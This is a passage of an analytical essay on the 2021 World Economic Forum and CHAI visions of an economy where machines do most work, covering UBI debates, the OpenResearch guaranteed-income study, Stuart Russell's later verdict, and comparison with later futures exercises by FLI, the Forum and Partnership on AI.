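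Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reported that critics saw the ideas as a cover for "regulatory nihilism". They have reason to be suspicious. The taxes would cost OpenAI's shareholders nothing until a legislature passed them, and Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) describes billionaires devising their own remedies for inequality to defuse a populist revolt. But a self-interested proposal can still be good. OpenAI calls the ideas early and exploratory. By June it had received more than 400 responses and was reviewing candidates for grants.

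Companies' political influence may be harder to deal with than their market share, since antitrust law mostly concerns competition and prices. In a lecture at Gresham College, Susskind (2026) named the growing political power of large technology companies as one of the main problems ahead, though he remained optimistic about AI and work. The vision would be failing if a handful of companies kept most of the industry's profits and wrote the rules they operated under.

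### Civic empowerment and human flourishing

In the last vision, paid work is no longer the centre of life. UBI covers basic needs, and people find well-being in unpaid activities such as exploration, self-improvement and volunteering. Catenacci compares it to *Star Trek*, where nobody needs money and the price of everything is zero. The comparison does not fit the policy very well, because people need a basic income only if things still have prices. Korinek considers "post-scarcity" a misnomer for the same reason, since even cheap resources have prices.

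Participants disagreed about whether this future would be good. Those who welcomed it saw an escape from the "shackles of traditional work", though they conceded that education hardly prepares anyone for it. Opponents saw UBI as an admission that most people will have nothing of economic value to contribute. In their view, machines would feed, house and entertain these people but otherwise leave them to themselves.

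This dispute is partly about facts. If machines do every task better and more cheaply, most people's labour will have little market value with or without a basic income, so the opponents are disputing that premise. If the premise overstates what machines can do, UBI could lead a government to stop looking for work that people could still do. The dispute is also about values. A volunteer who visits the sick is useful without earning anything, so losing economic value need not mean being useless. But wages also bring bargaining power, because workers can strike. People who live on a state payment can only vote, and they would depend on whoever controls the machines and the budget. The vision therefore needs something like realigned companies to be safe.

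In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), Keynes predicted that within a hundred years living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher, and that a fifteen-hour week might be enough to satisfy people's remaining need to work. Humanity would then face its permanent problem, how to use its freedom from economic need to live well. He dreaded the adjustment because people had been trained for too long to strive and not to enjoy. As evidence, he cited the wives of the well-to-do, whose wealth had relieved them of their traditional tasks and left many with nothing satisfying to do.

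Keynes was roughly right about growth but badly underestimated working hours, which are still usually 35 to 40 a week for full-time workers in rich countries. Part of the reason may be the desire to be ahead of others, which he distinguished from needs that people feel whatever others have. He thought this desire might be insatiable, and an economy ten times larger would not satisfy it either.

Russell also worries that people would lose much of their reason to learn if machines ran everything. He estimates that passing on civilisation has taken about a trillion person-years of teaching and learning, which continued without a break because each generation needed the knowledge. In the World Economic Forum podcast he recommends E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), in which people depend on a machine for everything. Catenacci lists the same danger among the vision's challenges,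 along with unequal access to meaningful activities. He also mentions attaching conditions to UBI, such as required education. A conditional payment would no longer be a basic income in the usual sense, and someone would have to decide which activities qualified.

The organisers tried to explore what such a life would be like. Techdirt's *How We Created A Virtual Workshop* describes a December 2020 event for about 90 people. In the final exercise, each participant played a person from the future and discussed what that person owed society and whether they could find meaning. This is a good way to find questions, but role-play by economists and novelists provides little evidence about how people would actually live without jobs.

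OpenResearch, a nonprofit that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman helped to found and fund, recruited 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 on low incomes in Texas and Illinois. It chose 1,000 of them at random to receive $1,000 a month for three years with no conditions, and paid the other 2,000 $50 a month for comparison. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that recipients worked about 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week less than the comparison group, and that their labour market participation rate was two percentage points lower. Excluding the payments, their income was about $1,500 a year lower. They received $11,400 a year more in payments than the comparison group, so their other income was lower by about 13 cents for each extra dollar.

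Most of them kept working. Of all their uses of time, leisure increased the most. Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in the quality of recipients' jobs and no significant effect on education or training overall, although younger recipients may have studied more. This is mildly discouraging for anyone who expects people to spend free time on self-improvement, but an hour or so a week is too little to change much about how someone lives.

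A permanent payment to everyone could have quite different effects. People who know that the money will stop after three years have a good reason to keep their jobs, so a permanent payment might reduce work more. But some recipients may have taken extra time off while they could, in which case a permanent payment might reduce work less. Paying a thousand people scattered across two states does not change local rents, the wages employers offer or what neighbours think of someone who does not work, but paying everyone might. Nobody in the experiment had to pay higher taxes to fund it. Above all, the experiment shows how people respond to extra money in an economy that still has jobs for them, while the vision is about people whose work nobody needs.

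The vision would be failing if volunteering, study and friendships declined as free time grew, or if the basic income fell steadily behind economic growth. The workshop participants warned about relying on such measures. They drew up dashboards of what a good society should optimise, then passed them to other groups, who worked out how pursuing those targets could go wrong.

### Where the six visions conflict

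The clearest conflict is between automating as much as possible to share the proceeds and limiting automation to protect jobs. Shared prosperity needs enormous growth, and human-centric AI would give up some of it. A tax on automation cannot fully serve both goals, because it raises money only from firms that automate despite the tax.

Governments could protect jobs while machines are only slightly cheaper than people, then share the proceeds of automation once they are much cheaper. But governments would have to recognise when to switch, and by then many workers, firms and unions would have reasons to defend the old policy.

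The visions also differ on whether a good life requires paid work. Civic empowerment assumes that people can live well without it, unlike the three visions built around jobs. This difference affects decisions about schools and welfare well before the machines are in use. A school that prepares children for new occupations will teach different things from one that prepares them for leisure, and a welfare system that pushes people into jobs makes little sense if there are few jobs.

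A less obvious conflict is between sharing wealth and dispersing power. A public fund that owned shares in the biggest AI companies would pay larger dividends when those companies had less competition. Citizens who lived on the dividends would have a financial reason to oppose the antitrust cases that the vision of realigned companies would require.

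## How the report was received and how later exercises compare

### Who took it up

Much of the early attention came from people connected with the project or repeated the project's own words, so it shows that the report circulated but not what readers thought of it. Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government called the report "landmark", but Caroline Jeanmaire, one of the contributors, was a doctoral student there. SwissCognitive's *AI vision for the future of work* (2021), which appeared four days after the report, is a reprint of Russell and Susskind's article, which the European Business Review also reprinted. The law firm Lewis Silkin listed the report with a description close to the Forum's.

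The Innovator comes closer to outside coverage, though its editor, Jennifer Schenker, has been a judge for the Forum's Tech Pioneers for 20 years. Its news item summarised four of the six visions without criticising any. It left out fulfilling jobs and civic empowerment, the two most relevant to how people would spend their days.

The clearest independent comment is a June 2022 summary by Catenacci, who works on privacy, surveillance and data ethics. Catenacci welcomed the report as the beginning of a conversation and wanted the next stage to be more specific about the main challenges and what policy and regulation could do about them. Catenacci also pointed out that well-being can only be the measure of success if someone is able to measure it. The lack of detail on these points is a real weakness in such brief visions.

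After publication, the report may have been most useful in teaching. BlueDot Impact (2024), which runs courses on AI safety, released an audio version on 16 April 2024 as a reading for its AI governance course. That day's other readings included a McKinsey report on the economic potential of generative AI and an essay by Sam Altman on how AI would change the economy. BlueDot warns students that the report predates ChatGPT, which seems to have shifted expert predictions of when AI could do most cognitive work. The warning is fair, since the survey date for machines doing every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. But it applies to the part about timing, and most of the difficulties with the visions would be the same whether the machines arrived in 2030 or 2060.

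Few scholarly works seem to cite the report, and there is no clear sign that any policy drew on it. Influence on policy is hard to trace, because officials borrow ideas without citing them and several of the proposals, such as UBI and automation taxes, were familiar long before 2021. Detailed criticism seems just as scarce, which is a poor result for a report whose stated aim, according to the World Economic Forum's page, was to start a discussion.

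### Russell's verdict four years later

Russell returned to the question on 4 December 2025 in *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI*, an episode of the podcast The Diary Of A CEO. The host, Steven Bartlett, asked what a child should study if artificial general intelligence (AGI) were five years away. Russell replied that even if developers also made AGI safe, Keynes's problem of how to live well without having to work would remain.

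He then asked the question that had opened the workshops: if AI can do all forms of human work, what world would you want your children to live in? He wanted to know the destination so that people could plan how to get there. He had asked hundreds of AI researchers, economists, science fiction writers and futurists in multiple workshops, and "no one has been able to describe that world". He added that he was not saying it was impossible. A few minutes later he repeated that a worthwhile world of this kind might exist and said he was "just waiting for someone to describe it".

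Russell almost certainly had the Forum's project in mind in this passage. He did not name it, but the question and the mix of people match it closely.

The closest Russell could come to an answer was Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which superintelligent machines care only about furthering human interests and find humans slightly boring. Even there, he said, the only people with a purpose are the roughly 0.001% who expand the civilisation's frontier, and everyone else is desperate to join them. Bartlett tried to describe a better life, with entertainment, retreats and long conversations. Russell thought it sounded like a cruise ship, the comparison he had used in 2020, and mentioned the film *WALL-E*, in which the passengers have become huge, helpless babies because they have no reason to be able to do anything.

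Russell's verdict is less damaging to the 2021 report than it sounds, because starting a discussion is a much smaller task than describing a world that satisfies him. Three of the six visions keep paid work at the centre, so they mostly leave his question unaddressed. Civic empowerment does offer an answer, which some participants liked and others hated. One could therefore say that people did describe a world they wanted but failed to persuade everyone else, which no description of the good life has ever done. Still, Russell is right to want more than a basic income plus volunteering, which is a very thin description of a world.

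Russell's point that no such world exists in science fiction is weaker evidence, since, as he observed, utopias make bad plots because nothing goes wrong in them. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024), a survey of methods for thinking about AI's future, makes the more general point that writers have to entertain, and there is no particular reason why an entertaining future should be a useful guide. The failure of several workshops is stronger evidence, but a workshop lasts hours or days, and inventing a convincing society probably takes longer.

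### Detail and a path

Later exercises asked participants for different things. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, ran a worldbuilding contest in 2022. The World Economic Forum published *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* in January 2026. Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and civil society groups, held a workshop with the Windfall Trust in Washington that July and described it in *Planning for More Than One Future*. XPRIZE's film competition also dates from 2026.

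| Exercise | Starting point | What participants produced |
|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum and CHAI, 2021 | A desirable economy where machines can do nearly all work | Ideas for six short visions, with policies and challenges |
| Future of Life Institute, 2022 | A peaceful 2045, at least five years after AGI arrives | A timeline, two stories, 14 written answers and a piece of art, music or video |
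| World Economic Forum, January 2026 | Fast or slow AI progress, with workers ready or unready for it | Views that fed into four scenarios for 2030 and nine strategies for businesses |
| Partnership on AI, July 2026 | One slow and one fast scenario for 2030 | Policy recommendations and a vote on the most promising |
| XPRIZE, 2026 | A hopeful future | Science fiction films |

The worldbuilding contest required by far the most detail. A complete timeline had at least two events and one statistic for every year from 2022 to 2045, or nearly 50 events in all. Each story followed one person through a day in 2045 in 750 to 1,000 words. The written answers could total about 3,750 words. The Future of Life Institute asked how each world had avoided an AI arms race, how unequal it was, and how long the richest 1% and the poorest 20% could expect to live. Entrants also had to say which human rights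 their world respected less than in 2022, which makes it hard to describe a world without drawbacks.

These requirements can expose gaps that are easy to miss in a three-sentence vision. Someone who writes that a global tax regime exists by 2045 has to choose the year it began and an earlier event that made governments agree, and someone describing a day in the life has to decide how the person spends it. The 2021 participants had worked backward from the future to present policy, but the published visions list policies without dates or an order. A team from two Cambridge research centres won second prize, according to CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), so the format could attract specialists as well as novelists. The institute also had some reason to expect practical results, because several of its policy initiatives had begun at a worldbuilding event in 2019.

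But detail makes a future easier to check without making it more likely, and the contest's rules settled much of each future in advance. Entrants had to assume that there had been no major wars or other catastrophes and that the United States, the European Union and China had kept an uneasy balance of power. When the institute announced the contest on the Effective Altruism Forum, several commenters objected that AGI would upset that balance almost at once. One of the people responsible for the rules replied that they were deliberately conservative and changed one thing at a time.

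Another commenter raised a more fundamental objection, that optimistic stories can lead to bad policy. If somebody had asked for such stories about the coming pandemic in January 2020, the commenter argued, writers would have made the virus less infectious, the masks more effective and the public more obedient, and policies based on those stories would have failed. The commenter advised writers to be realistic about things nobody controls and as ambitious as they like about what people do.

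The advice is also a useful test of the 2021 visions. In the vision of shared economic prosperity, governments could choose to adopt the global tax regime, however difficult that would be, but the tenfold growth depends largely on how the technology develops. The vision of human-centric AI depends on enough useful technologies that complement workers. Governments can fund research into these technologies but can't guarantee that it will succeed. The report would have been more helpful if it had separated its assumptions about technology from its policies.

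The 46 participants in Partnership on AI's exercise instead worked backward from two scenarios for 2030 that nobody had chosen as goals. In the slow scenario, disruption is gradual, and workers face too few hours and unstable earnings. In the fast one, jobs disappear faster than new ones appear. The organisers wanted to know which actions would be worth starting in 2026 in either case. This approach avoids having to agree on an ideal society and produces advice that a legislator could use now. Proposals that drew more support in the American discussions included taxes on AI-generated wealth and wider collective bargaining. Another was to expand Medicare and Social Security toward services that do not depend on having a job, because a fast transition might leave no time to create new programmes.

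Using two speeds of progress also revealed a disagreement that a single vision would have hidden. American participants generally prioritised training in both scenarios. Participants in the global discussions were more likely to see training as suited to the slow scenario, and leaned toward public investment and social protection in the fast one. If they are right, the 2021 vision of flexible labour markets is a good plan only if progress is slow.

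The workshop also discussed when governments should switch from protecting jobs to sharing the proceeds of automation. Some groups proposed automatic triggers, such as one that would expand unemployment insurance. Others answered that governments have historically built such policies only after a crisis forced them to. The groups did not settle the disagreement, but the six visions needed this kind of debate.

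### Bad outcomes

The 2021 report gave each vision a list of challenges, and one workshop exercise asked how the pursuit of good targets could go wrong. But none of its six sketches shows a society in which things have gone wrong. The Forum's 2026 paper includes such societies by design. It combines two uncertainties, how fast AI advances and how ready workers are, to get four scenarios:

| | Workers widely ready | Few workers ready |
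|---|---|---|
| Exponential AI progress | Supercharged Progress | The Age of Displacement |
| Incremental AI progress | Co-Pilot Economy | Stalled Progress |

The Age of Displacement is the worst scenario for workers. Automation becomes much cheaper than retraining, whole families of occupations shrink or vanish, and unemployment spikes. Some governments try to restrict mass deployment, but competition makes the restrictions impossible to sustain. This directly challenges the human-centric vision, which relies on roughly this kind of restraint.

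Supercharged Progress is more surprising because inequality widens and wages plummet across most sectors, even though world output grows at nearly double-digit rates and workers are well prepared. Those conditions sound like two of the 2021 visions coming true together. In care and hospitality, pay slowly erodes as more people compete for the remaining jobs that depend on human contact. The Forum had published a vision just over four years earlier that presented such jobs as the benefit of automation.

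The Forum did not calculate its scenarios. It gives current figures for unemployment, productivity growth and other indicators, with arrows for the direction in which each might move, and states that the directions are only illustrative. It also does not ask which scenario people should want. Its nine "no-regret" strategies are for businesses and include investing in data infrastructure and aligning technology with talent. A company could follow all nine and do well in the Age of Displacement even if its former employees did badly.

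Thinking about a bad case can also show that the available remedies are too small. Many participants in Washington worried that their proposals might not match the disruption of the fast scenario, and Partnership on AI treats this worry as a finding. It would have been harder to reach from the 2021 visions, because each begins with the problem mostly solved.

### What the public wants

Neither the 2021 workshops nor the three later exercises that asked for worlds, scenarios or policies tested their results on a representative sample of the public. The worldbuilding contest was the most open, with 352 people from 44 countries in 144 teams. The institute invited readers to comment on the 20 finalists, and Wagner encouraged this in *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*. But Wagner was a contestant writing for a forum whose readers already cared about AI, and volunteers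 from such a group don't represent the general public.

The 2026 Forum paper relied on chief strategy officers and other experts. It also cites a survey of more than 10,000 executives, 54% of whom expected AI to displace existing jobs and only 12% of whom expected it to raise wages. The survey is useful for understanding what employers expect, but it doesn't show what their employees would like. Partnership on AI's exercise represented workers better. Its 46 invited participants were a small group, but they included union officials, who can speak for workers in a way that economists and novelists can't. About a third of the participants came from industry, including frontier AI companies, and most of the rest came from labour unions or civil society.

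Films could reach far more people, as Russell and Bouée hoped in 2020. A film can make it easier to imagine living in a particular future, and viewers' reactions can show whether they find that future attractive. Films are much worse for testing whether it would work, since they can show a family enjoying dinner without explaining who pays for it.

A better test would let members of the public question experts before giving an opinion. Avin describes a Royal Society study of machine learning that compared an ordinary poll with the views of groups that had talked to experts and discussed the questions at length. A similar study could present the six visions and their costs to a random sample of people, including warehouse workers and taxi drivers, who have not yet been asked. Many might choose to protect jobs at first and change their minds on hearing how much poorer this could make them,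 while others might accept being poorer.
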